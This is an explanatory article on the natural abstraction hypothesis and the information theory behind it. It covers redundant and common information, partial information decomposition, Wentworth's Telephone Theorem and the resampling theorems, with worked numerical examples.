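# Redundant encoding of information in physical systems and the natural abstraction hypothesis

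## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and why does redundancy matter to it?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a short summary of a physical system contains nearly everything about the system that matters far away, and that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. For example, a litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can work out how hard the air will push on a piston from just the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), stated the hypothesis in 2021 and has worked on its mathematics since.

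One version of the hypothesis identifies those summaries with redundant information, which an observer could recover from each of several separate parts of a system. For example, an observer could work out the speed of a turning wheel from any piece of its rim. Plenty of the information in a system is not redundant. If a spy writes a message in cipher and sends the key by another courier, someone would need both packets to recover the message.

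### The two claims

The first claim is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" has a much lower dimension than the system itself (Wentworth 2021, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*). Dimension here is roughly how many numbers it takes to specify something, and "far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or many steps of cause and effect removed. The molecules of a resistor move in ways nobody could list, but the rest of the circuit responds only to the relation V = IR between voltage and current, so a single number, the resistance R, is enough to describe the resistor's effect on the circuit. Billions of things could conceivably influence a sled's speed on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John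 Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the example of his water bottle, which contains about a mole of particles (some 6 × 10²³) but needs only six numbers to specify its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

These examples come from physics and engineering, where one would expect the claim to hold best. A reader who replied under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* named the social sciences as an exception, and also doubted that the summary has a definite size. For example, one can predict slightly better than with the ideal gas law alone by also checking for wind currents in the box. On that view, the sensible question is how much information about distant parts of the system each additional dimension provides.

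The second claim is that a wide variety of "cognitive architectures", or kinds of mind, will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth listed as a separate sub-claim that these summaries are the objects and concepts people use in everyday thought, but it is easiest to treat humans as one of those kinds of mind. The claim allows minds to lack some concepts. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. But Wentworth maintains that the available concepts are approximately discrete, so two people's concepts of snow will not differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

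His favourite evidence is how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures of a million bits, and a rule for which ones contain an apple assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Finding the right one by elimination would take something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies manage with one or two, so they must have narrowed the candidates down to a few before anyone said "apple". That seems right, but it isn't enough to establish the second claim, because babies and their parents have nearly the same brain, and the narrowing could come from the brain as easily as from the world.

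Wentworth said that the hypothesis is empirical and that in 2021 nobody had the tools to test it. He wanted an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment.

### Either claim without the other

Even if the first claim is true and compact summaries exist, minds could still settle on different ones. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) imagined a six-by-six grid of black or white squares and an agent that moves a cursor and flips colours. One agent scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle. Both see the same grid and have the same amount of memory, which is too small to store a separate rule for every square. Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim"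 and "middle".

This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The grid starts in a random configuration, and if the colours are independent, no square carries information about any other, so there is no good summary of the grid for either agent to miss. The game does show that goals shape concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators, also mentioned in the discussion under Wentworth's essay, are a better case. They steer between two islands by imagining a third and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency harbour, while the navigators had great trouble with maps drawn from above, yet both groups had compact summaries of the same ocean that they could sail by.

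Wentworth replied to Harwood in the comments that finding agents with different goals that fail to converge would be one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis, but only if the agents have fairly general abilities. A narrow agent will use a subset of the natural concepts. Humans, for example, cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once human abilities had grown enough. This is reasonable, but it makes the second claim harder to test, because disagreement between simple agents counts against it only when their concepts fall outside the common set or blend into one another.

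Minds could converge on similar concepts even if the world doesn't supply the summary. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water. Likewise, learners with similar data and pressures might arrive at similar concepts, which might diverge if the pressures changed. The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. They label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a trace of added noise, barely visible to a person, makes a classifier label the apple a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image, the classifiers matched human judgment more closely. To make them label a cloud a mountain, an attacker had to draw in a dark outline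 and reuse the white pixels as snow. The human-like concept therefore depended on a design choice as well as on the pictures.

One commenter objected that nearly all learners face the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to save time and memory. If so, the two hypotheses differ much less. But the essay is still right in its main point, that agreement among similar learners is poor evidence that the concept they agree on is a feature of the world.

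### Four ideas from information theory

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If a clerk writes down the result of a fair coin toss without error, the result and the record share one bit. If the clerk gets it wrong one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits.

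Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given a third, z, if neither gives any further information about the other once z is known: P(x,y|z) = P(x|z) P(y|z). Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the example of rolling a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes gives someone who doesn't know the bias a reason to expect another six, but tells someone who knows the bias nothing about the next roll.

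The loading of the die is also a latent variable, one that a modeller does not observe directly but uses to explain what she does observe.

In these terms, the first claim is that the details of far-apart parts of a system are close to independent given some low-dimensional latent variable. For example, someone who knows how a resistor behaves as a component can learn nothing more about a distant part of the circuit from the positions of the resistor's molecules. The second claim is about which latent variables different minds will use. It faces a well-known difficulty, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two modellers can agree on every prediction and still explain the observations with quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one modeller's variable must be a function of the other's, and redundancy is one of them.

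### Pencils and gears

Wentworth's later essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* opens with the example of pencils. Someone can learn from any of the world's many pencils that a pencil usually has a graphite core inside a wooden case, and can then predict what the next one contains. Wentworth suggests that a good concept is one that people can learn about and apply in many places.

The same holds inside a single object, such as a gear turning in a gearbox. An observer could work out the rotation speed of the whole gear from a small patch of metal by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms, so that their thermal motion mostly cancels, and accounting for its distance from the axle. A different patch would give the same answer. Once the observer knows the speed, she can predict how every other patch is moving. The velocity of a single atom isn't useful in this way, because nobody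 can reconstruct it from a patch on the far side of the gear.

Whether information about a thing is redundant depends on the thing's surroundings as well as the thing itself. In the discussion under the 2021 essay, Wentworth gives the example of a single tree left after the Earth is destroyed. Much of the tree's DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away. But where there are forests of genetically similar trees, a tree-like DNA sequence can be a natural abstraction, even though it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

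Redundancy might connect the two claims. If information is available in many places, observers in different positions can get it from different parts of the system. If it also helps predict what happens in many places, it will probably be relevant to whatever a given observer wants. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the movement of each hair because those effects fade before they reach it. Nearly any other animal near the cat could ignore them too. This makes convergence more likely but not certain, since a mind can leave available information unused or combine it with other information in an idiosyncratic way.

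### The redundant information hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, separated two ideas that people had conflated. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are "well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information". The first could be true and the second false if minds converge on variables that can't be read off from many separate parts of a system.

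Under the hypothesis, every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, meaning that it can be calculated from that information, but not every such function is a natural abstraction. For example, the gear's temperature and rotation speed are both redundant across its patches, so five times the speed plus three times the temperature is redundant too, but nobody has a use for that quantity as a concept. Redundancy can therefore narrow the list of candidates, but choosing among them requires some other criterion.

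The hypothesis would also be empty if nearly all information were redundant, because redundancy would then not distinguish some information from the rest. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore list as a further sub-claim that most information in our universe is not redundant. The proposed reason is that physical influences pass only between neighbours, and noise and chaos degrade most information on the way. Wentworth has theorems about what information survives. Based on them, he wrote that the low-dimensionality claim was "basically proven", though he granted that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, seemingly correctly, that the claim is about exactly that dimension. They do think there is substantial evidence for many of the key claims, but more from intuition and examples than from the theorems.

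The hypothesis matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. If human concepts correspond to variables that any good predictor of the world would represent, researchers can describe those variables mathematically in advance and look for them in the network. Otherwise, the network may not contain them. The evidence so far is mixed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that in a few studies, more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations than weaker ones did. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers at the Swiss university EPFL re-examined what the similarity scores behind such findings mean and found a more complicated picture. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite work in which networks with the same architecture, given the same data in the same order, still learned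 different representations.

The case for redundancy depends on the answers to three questions. The first is how to define redundancy, since requiring every patch of a gear to carry the information is stricter than requiring the information to survive the loss of any one patch. The second is how much of a system's information is redundant under the chosen definition, and why. The third is whether learners surrounded by redundant information must form the same concepts, and whether the concepts people actually use are redundant in the first place.

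## What makes information redundant and not merely present?

Suppose a programmer tosses a fair coin and wants to store the result, a single bit, in five memory cells. She could copy the bit into all five. She could write it in the third cell and fill the other four with random bits. Or she could store it as a parity, filling four cells with random bits and setting the fifth so that the total number of 1s is odd for heads and even for tails.

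In each case the five cells together contain exactly one bit about the toss, because anyone who reads all of them can work out the result. The mutual information between the toss and the whole therefore cannot distinguish the three arrangements. They differ in which cells a reader needs. Any one of the copies is enough. If a single cell holds the result, the reader needs that cell, and the other four give no information. If the result is stored as the parity of the cells, she needs all five. Any four give no information, because the missing one is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and its value determines the result.

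### Strong and weak redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable Λ redundant over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system if every part determines it, so that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for some function fᵢ of each part. Their approximate version of this condition, which is known as strong redundancy, requires only that H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where ε is a small number of bits. The five copies satisfy the condition exactly, since any one cell reveals the toss. The parity cells fail it as badly as possible, because reading any one of them leaves a full bit of uncertainty.

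*Abstractions as Redundant Information* starts from a more lenient idea. Given the genomes of many random people, Wentworth counts information as redundant if someone could still work it out after discarding any one of them. Formally, Λ is weakly redundant if H(Λ|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where X₋ᵢ means all the parts except Xᵢ. With only two parts, weak and strong redundancy are the same, because leaving out one part leaves only the other. With more parts, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy but not the reverse.

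For example, the programmer could put a random bit in cell 1 and choose cell 2 so that the parity of the pair gives the toss. She does the same with cells 3 and 4, using a fresh random bit, and leaves cell 5 blank. If any one cell fails, at least one pair is still intact, so the toss is weakly redundant with ε = 0, even though no single cell has any information about it.

| How the cells store the bit | Bits in the whole | Bits in one cell | Cells that suffice | Strong redundancy | Weak redundancy |
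|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies | 1 | 1 | Any one | Yes | Yes |
| One cell | 1 | 1 in that cell, 0 in the rest | That cell | No | No |
| Parity of each of two pairs | 1 | 0 | Either whole pair | No | Yes |
| Parity of all five | 1 | 0 | All five | No | No |

A die of unknown bias is a less artificial case. One roll gives little information about the bias, but any 999 out of 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate as the full thousand. The bias is therefore approximately weakly redundant over the rolls, but far from strongly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another. Each batch is enough for a close estimate, so the bias is approximately strongly redundant over the two batches. Regrouping also reduces the error in their theorems, which grows with the number of parts.

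If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, one toss gives about 0.28 bits of information about that chance, 500 tosses give about 3.9 bits, and 1,000 tosses give about 4.4. Half of the tosses therefore give nearly 90% of the information in all 1,000.

A close estimate of the bias does not satisfy the definition, because a bias is a real number with endless decimal places, and no finite number of rolls reduces the uncertainty about all of them to a small ε. Satisfying the definition requires a coarser variable. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is close to one half, the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority,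 whereas a single toss would leave about 0.81 bits. The direction of a coin's bias can therefore be redundant over batches of tosses even though the tenth decimal place of the bias is not.

Grouping small parts into larger ones doesn't always turn weak redundancy into strong redundancy. It does for the two parity pairs, since cells 1 and 2 can form one group and the remaining cells another, and each group determines the toss. But suppose the programmer has three cells that each hold a digit from 0 to 2. She stores the bit b as r, r + b and r + 2b, where r is a random digit and she keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. Any two cells determine b, because she can subtract one from the other, so b is weakly redundant. But any division into two groups leaves one cell on its own, and a single cell is uniformly random, so it gives no information about b. Grouping works for dice because each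 roll adds a little evidence independently of the rest.

### Why exact definitions find so little

Real records contain errors. If two fair bits agree 99% of the time, no information is redundant across them under the exact definition, even though their mutual information is 1 − h(0.01) ≈ 0.92 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Information theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name "common information". *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces it with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes against a blue sky and one of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the common information of the two sets is the number of bits it takes to describe the sky. The formal problem is to define this quantity precisely for any pair of variables X and Y.

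Peter Gács and János Körner proposed one answer in 1973. Imagine that one person sees X and another sees Y. Without talking to each other, each computes something from what they see, and the two results must match with probability 1. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy that the matching result can have:

C_GK(X;Y) = max H(f(X)), over all functions f and g with f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

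Wentworth and Lorell call an equality of this kind a deterministic constraint. The Gács–Körner quantity is thus the size of the largest variable that is exactly strongly redundant over X and Y. If both people see the same coin toss along with some private noise, they can both report the toss, and the quantity is one bit.

For the two bits that agree 99% of the time, the only results that always match are constants, which have zero entropy. If the first person's result depends on her bit at all, the second person's result has to depend on his, and the two results will differ 1% of the time. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), the Gács–Körner quantity is zero for most distributions of practical interest. It is also zero for Carol's two batches of tosses, since any sequence in the first batch could occur with any sequence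 in the second.

Wentworth's resampling procedure is just as strict when run for long enough, because only deterministic constraints survive it indefinitely. The procedure repeatedly replaces the value of one variable at a time with a new draw from its distribution given the others. If a coin toss has a perfect written record, redrawing either the toss or the record always gives back the same value. If the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, almost no information about the original toss survives 100 rounds. The pair with 99% agreement does better, but after 100 redraws only about 0.013 bits of information about the starting values remain.

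Aaron Wyner asked a different question in 1975. How much information must a third variable W contain about X and Y for the two to become independent once W is known? *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives the definition as

C_W(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), over all W with I(X;Y|W) = 0,

along with a formula for two fair bits that sometimes disagree. At 99% agreement, the formula gives about 0.99 bits. The best W is a hidden fair bit, and X and Y are each a copy of it with an error rate of about 0.5%. The copies then disagree about 1% of the time, as they should, and their errors are independent.

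So the same two bits have a Gács–Körner common information of 0, a mutual information of 0.92 bits and a Wyner common information of 0.99 bits. The gap is wider for continuous quantities. If two patches of a gear give noisy estimates of its speed that are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, the three values are 0, about 2.8 and about 3.8 bits. Gács–Körner common information measures the largest exactly redundant latent variable, while Wyner common information measures the smallest one that satisfies mediation. A natural latent must satisfy both redundancy and mediation, which no single variable can do exactly for noisy data.

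An approximate definition gives a more sensible answer. Reading either of the two bits leaves only about 0.046 bits of uncertainty about Wyner's hidden bit, so with ε = 0.05 the hidden bit, which has a full bit of entropy, counts as strongly redundant. Allowing this small error raises the amount of redundant information from zero to one bit, which is why a theory of redundancy for physical systems has to be approximate.

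It makes more sense to compare the allowance ε with the entropy of Λ than with a fixed number of bits. Suppose Λ is whether an alarm goes off on a given day, which happens at random on one day in a thousand. Its entropy is only about 0.011 bits, so it satisfies H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ 0.05 for any parts, including parts that have nothing to do with the alarm. Physicists make a similar comparison when they count how many fragments of an environment each supply nearly all the information about an object.

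Karakasis and Saad point out that the Gács–Körner and Wyner quantities give the amount of information two sets of measurements share, but don't identify what that information is. Someone looking for natural abstractions wants to know what the shared variable is as well as how much information it contains.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Strong redundancy is a yes-or-no test for a whole variable, but often only some of the information about a variable is redundant. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition as a way to measure how much. It divides up the information that a set of sources provides about a target S. With two sources, R₁ and R₂, there are four parts: redundant information that each source provides on its own, unique information from R₁, unique information from R₂, and synergistic information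 that requires both.

When two sources are both copies of a one-bit target, all of their information about it is redundant. All of it is synergistic if the target is instead the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The parity of five cells extends XOR to more sources. It matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because many high-level concepts may be closer to parities than to copies.

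Mixtures are harder. The four parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(S;R₁) = redundant + unique to R₁

I(S;R₂) = redundant + unique to R₂

I(S;R₁,R₂) = redundant + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergistic

Redundant information, synergistic information and the unique information in each of two sources make four unknowns, but mutual information with the target gives only three equations, one for each source and one for the pair. For example, take a target made of two independent fair bits, A and B. In one system, R₁ holds A and R₂ holds B. In another, both sources hold A, and each also holds a random-looking bit such that the XOR of those two bits is B. In both systems, each source provides one bit about the target and the pair provides two, so all three mutual informations are the same. But the first system is naturally described as having two unique bits, and the second as having one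 redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

The shortage of equations gets much worse with more sources, because the framework then needs combinations such as "available from cell 1 alone, or from cells 2 and 3 together". In the two parity pairs, for example, the toss is synergistic within each pair and redundant between them. Williams and Beer arrange these combinations in a hierarchy called the redundancy lattice. For five cells, the lattice has 7,579 parts, but the mutual informations give only 31 equations.

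To close the gap, someone has to define redundancy separately. Williams and Beer did so by looking at one outcome of the target at a time. For each outcome s, they calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of s on average. They take the smallest of these amounts, since every source provides at least that much, and average the result over outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(s) minᵢ I(S = s; Rᵢ).

I_min is one bit in the copy case and zero in the XOR case, as one would want. But it also gives one bit of redundancy in the earlier system where R₁ holds A and R₂ holds B, even though the two sources are independent. Each outcome in that system has a probability of one quarter, or two bits of surprise, and either source reduces that to one bit, so the smallest reduction is always one bit.

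### Why researchers still disagree

In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), Harder and colleagues objected that I_min can count information as redundant when two sources provide the same amount of information about different things. They proposed the identity property, which requires that when the target consists of the two sources together, the redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent bits.

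The identity property seems less obviously right once the outcomes are relabeled. If the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 are called A, B, C and D, then when the outcome is A, the first source rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so the sources now seem to overlap, even though the probabilities haven't changed. Some researchers accept this overlap, while others think that how the target was constructed should count, even though the probabilities alone don't reveal it.

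Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no decomposition on the lattice can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property without some of its parts being negative. The proof uses two random cells and a third that is their parity, and takes all three together as the target. Each cell provides one bit about the target, and the target has only two bits of entropy, so if no part is negative, the three bits must overlap and some redundancy must be positive. But any two of the cells are independent and determine the third, so the target is equivalent to those two cells, and the identity property requires their redundancy to be zero.

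A more recent result is harder to avoid because it does not assume the disputed identity property. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that three familiar features of ordinary information cannot all hold for redundancy: no part is negative, relabelling outcomes changes nothing, and the chain rule applies. Under the chain rule, the information about a pair of variables equals the information about one of them plus the information about the other once the first is known.

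The proof needs only two independent random bits as sources, and a target made of the first bit and the parity of the two. If the first bit is counted first, the total redundancy is zero, because the second source carries no information about the first bit, and once the first bit is known, the first source adds no information about the parity. If the parity is counted first, neither source alone carries any information about it, but once the parity is known, either source reveals the first bit, which makes one bit of redundancy. The same target therefore has zero bits or one bit of redundancy depending on the order. Any two of the three features can hold together.

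Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, also found that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's original axioms. They count at least 19 approaches to the framework and find no consensus on which is best. One popular measure satisfies 16 of the properties they consider, more than any other, but works only for two sources. Other measures work for any number of sources but allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation. A measure modelled on the Gács–Körner quantity isn't continuous, so a trace of noise can reduce the measured redundancy to zero. Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a measure according to the application. Someone studying noisy biological data, for example, has good reason to require continuity.

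Others think the problem is the lattice. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) observes that synergistic components can add up to more than a system's total entropy. In the three-cell parity system, each pair of cells provides one synergistic bit about the third, so the synergistic components total three bits in a system with only two bits of entropy. The paper concludes that researchers have to relax the rule that the parts sum to the whole. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) argues further against the lattice.

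The dispute affects some questions about natural abstractions much more than others. If every source completely determines the target, any decomposition without negative parts must make all of the target's entropy redundant, as Matthias and colleagues show for pairs of sources. Strong redundancy describes this situation, so one can ask whether a gas's temperature is redundant over large chunks of the gas without settling which measure is right. The choice of measure matters more when asking how many bits of the gas's entire state are redundant, because the target is then all the chunks together, and the field has been divided over such cases since 2012.

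## Which information survives over long distances?

In the game of telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers a message to the next. By the end the words are usually scrambled, but the last player can often still guess how long the original message was. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) argues that all long-distance influence in physics works like this. For example, a toaster affects a thermometer across the kitchen only through many layers of air, each of which affects the next.

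In the simplest version, the message is one random bit and each player has a 10% chance of passing on the wrong value. After one step, the message carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original. After two steps it carries 0.32 bits, after five steps 0.08, and after ten steps 0.008.

Now suppose the message has two bits. The players always pass on the first bit correctly but get the second wrong 10% of the time. The message carries 1.53 bits about the original after one step and 1.008 after ten. By then, nearly all the remaining information is in the bit that the players never get wrong. The Telephone Theorem generalises this to any chain. Far enough along, any information that remains must pass almost perfectly from each layer to the next.

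### From layers to constraints

Wentworth models a system as a network of variables, with arrows for direct causal influence. A Markov blanket is a cut that divides the network into an inner and an outer piece. Everything that passes between the pieces has to cross the cut, so someone who knows all the values that cross it can learn nothing more about one piece from the other. The walls of a closed box are one example, if the cut also includes the state of the contents when someone closes and opens the box.

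The theorem requires a series of these cuts, each enclosing the one before, like shells of air around the toaster. M₀ stands for the source, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on stand for the successive shells. The cuts can also follow one another in time, as with successive snapshots of all the molecules in a gas.

A layer must include every route by which the information could travel. In conversation, for example, someone who mishears a message can ask for it again a week later. This is consistent with the pattern because the speaker's memory holds the message during that week, so every layer in between must include that memory.

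The argument then has five steps:

1. Nobody can learn more about the source from a later layer than from an earlier one, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). This is the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information cannot be negative.
3. A quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach a limit, provided that it was finite to begin with.
4. Once the mutual information is very close to its limit, each further layer can lose only a very small amount.
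5. If a layer loses nothing at all, an observer who sees Mₙ and an observer who sees Mₙ₊₁ must draw the same conclusions about the source.

The last step follows from comparing two ways of predicting M₀. Someone who knows both layers can ignore Mₙ₊₁, because Mₙ screens it off from the source. If the outer layer has lost nothing, she can equally well ignore Mₙ. Therefore P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of values that can occur together. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for the whole probability distribution of the source given Mₙ, then

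fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

This is the same kind of deterministic constraint as in the Gács–Körner definition of common information. In the two-bit message, the constraint is that the first bit is the same at every step.

The functions can differ from layer to layer. The air gets steadily cooler further from the toaster, but this cooling does not destroy information the way unpredictable air currents do, because an observer who knows how quickly the air cools can correct for it.

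For a gas in a sealed box, Wentworth takes the layers to be snapshots at successive times. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties about the molecules until a snapshot is useless for predicting where any one molecule will be much later. But the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same across snapshots. Wentworth concludes that these three numbers, or equivalently the temperature, density and pressure, are all that matter for long-term predictions. If physicists found another conserved quantity, they would have to add it to the list.

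### How copies get information past the noise

Information can survive over long distances without exact constraints at every layer, because the constraints only have to become exact in the limit. Wentworth calls this a "big loophole" and thinks it matters mainly when a system carries the same information in many copies. Without the loophole, very little information would travel far, since few links between one piece of matter and the next are perfect.

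Suppose that 101 memory cells all hold the same bit. At each step, noise flips each cell with a probability of 10%, and then a circuit resets all the cells to the majority value. The system loses the bit only if noise flips at least 51 cells in the same step, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. With only three cells, noise flips the majority with a probability of 2.8% per step, and 0.24 bits of information remain after ten steps, compared with 0.008 bits for a single cell.

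Copying information without correcting errors only delays its loss. If the 101 cells run for ten steps without being reset, a vote at the end gives the wrong answer about 14% of the time. After 20 steps it is wrong about 45% of the time, which is nearly as bad as guessing.

The corrected cells eventually lose the bit too, because noise will at some point flip a majority of any fixed number of copies. The limit in the theorem is therefore zero. But at one step per second, losing the bit would take about two million times the current age of the universe, so the limit is a poor guide to what a system with many copies retains over any period that matters.

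Wentworth's own example has a growing number of copies. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. She cuts two new pieces to match each of those, throws the old ones away, and keeps repeating this. Every cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. No string matches its parent exactly, so no exact constraint links one generation to the next. But the average length changes less and less, because each generation has twice as many strings and their errors mostly cancel. Together, the strings in generation n give as much information about the original length as a single measurement with an error of σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which never exceeds σ.

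With only one copy per generation, the error after n generations would be σ√n, which grows without limit. If the original lengths varied with a standard deviation of 10σ, a single line of copies would retain half a bit after 100 generations and 0.007 bits after 10,000. The doubling strings would retain about 3.3 bits however many generations passed.

Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves an average over independent errors like this one. This is not true of all possible systems, because information can also survive without copies or averaging in a medium that becomes less noisy over time. Suppose the chance of an error in a single bit is 10% at the first step, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third, and so on. About half a bit of information then survives forever. A footprint in wet cement is a rough physical example, since rain can blur it in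 the first hour but hardly affects it a week later.

### Discarding parts and redrawing them

The Telephone Theorem gives a summary for one series of layers, and another series might give a different one. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth looked for a single summary that would work for every series. He used a resampling procedure that redraws one part at a time given all the others. If the parts are the genomes of many people, a redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree. If 10% of the others have some mutation, the redrawn genome will have it with a probability of roughly 10%. After many rounds, the information that remains about the starting values should be the redundant information.

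If a coin toss and its written record are repeatedly redrawn, each based on the other, a perfect record preserves the result indefinitely, because each stores the information while the other is redrawn. But if the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, redrawing the toss from a record of "heads" gives heads only 90% of the time. Once a redraw gives tails, the next record will probably also read "tails", and no other copy remains to correct it. Errors accumulate as in a game of telephone, and after ten redraws the latest value carries only 0.008 bits of information about the starting record. If the toss had 101 separate records, each with a 10% chance of error, a round of redrawing would change the toss with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

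Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that this procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions. Statisticians want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, while Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that persists for a very long time.

His second example is a stick that someone has measured n times, with an independent error of standard deviation σ each time. If she redraws the length given the measurements, the new length will differ from their average by about σ/√n. She then redraws all the measurements given the new length, and their average differs from that length by about σ/√n. These random shifts partly cancel, so after T rounds the total drift is about σ√(2T/n).

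For example, with 100 measurements that each have a typical error of 1 mm, the estimate drifts by about 0.14 mm per round and 1.4 mm over 100 rounds, which is more than the error of a single measurement. With a million measurements, it drifts by about 0.014 mm over 100 rounds.

Whether the procedure conserves the length therefore depends on which number goes to infinity first. Enough rounds will erase everything if the number of measurements is fixed, while for a fixed number of rounds, the drift can be made as small as one likes by taking enough measurements. In practice, Wentworth counts the length as approximately conserved when n is large, because it then takes a long time to lose. He left the general problem of the limits to a mathematician.

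Copies protect bits much better than they protect lengths. A length measured 101 times drifts by σ in about 50 rounds, while a bit with 101 records should last for more than 10²³ rounds. If a few of the bit's records are wrong, the next redraw corrects them because most of the records are still right, but nothing corrects a length that has drifted, because the new measurements are of the drifted length.

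### The two resampling theorems

Wentworth stated two results for systems with infinitely many variables. Both concern F, a variable that contains everything resampling conserves.

First, resampling preserves locality. If each variable in the original system interacts directly only with its neighbours, this remains true once F is fixed. For example, someone who knows the speed of a gear can still assume that the vibrations of one piece of metal affect a distant piece only through the metal in between.

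The second is that F makes distant parts independent. For any infinite series of nested, non-overlapping layers B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on,

I(B₁;Bₙ|F) → 0 as n → ∞.

The argument for independence starts from the Telephone Theorem. Information that travels far must be readable from each layer along the way. When the procedure redraws a variable in one layer, the other layers still determine that information, so the new value has to agree with them. Resampling therefore conserves the information, so F contains it. Distant layers share no other information, which makes them independent given F. Since F does not depend on how the layers are drawn, the same summary works for any choice of layers.

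This argument needs the locality theorem to be true, because learning something new can make independent things dependent. Two coin tosses are independent, but someone who learns that they matched can work out one from the other. If F contained facts of that kind about distant parts of a system, knowing F would make those parts dependent. The locality theorem would rule this out, but Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of it is incorrect and that the theorem itself might be wrong. The independence theorem therefore has no complete proof either.

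Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch an argument for a weaker claim, that every summary from the Telephone Theorem is a function of what resampling conserves. It seems plausible, but they did not formalise it and are not sure it can be proved. They also note that redrawing one variable at a time is too lenient a test. Two neighbouring atoms that always move together would preserve each other's positions indefinitely, even if those positions had no effect anywhere else. They suggest redrawing several variables at once, but this requires deciding how many.

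Finite systems are also a problem for resampling. In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang observed that if the number of variables is finite, no information remains in the end. This assumes that every combination of values is possible, which isn't true of the perfectly recorded coin toss. If the number of variables is infinite, the conserved information may be infinite too, and F would then not be a short summary. The world contains a finite number of pencils, so the theory needs a version that works for finite numbers and allows small errors.

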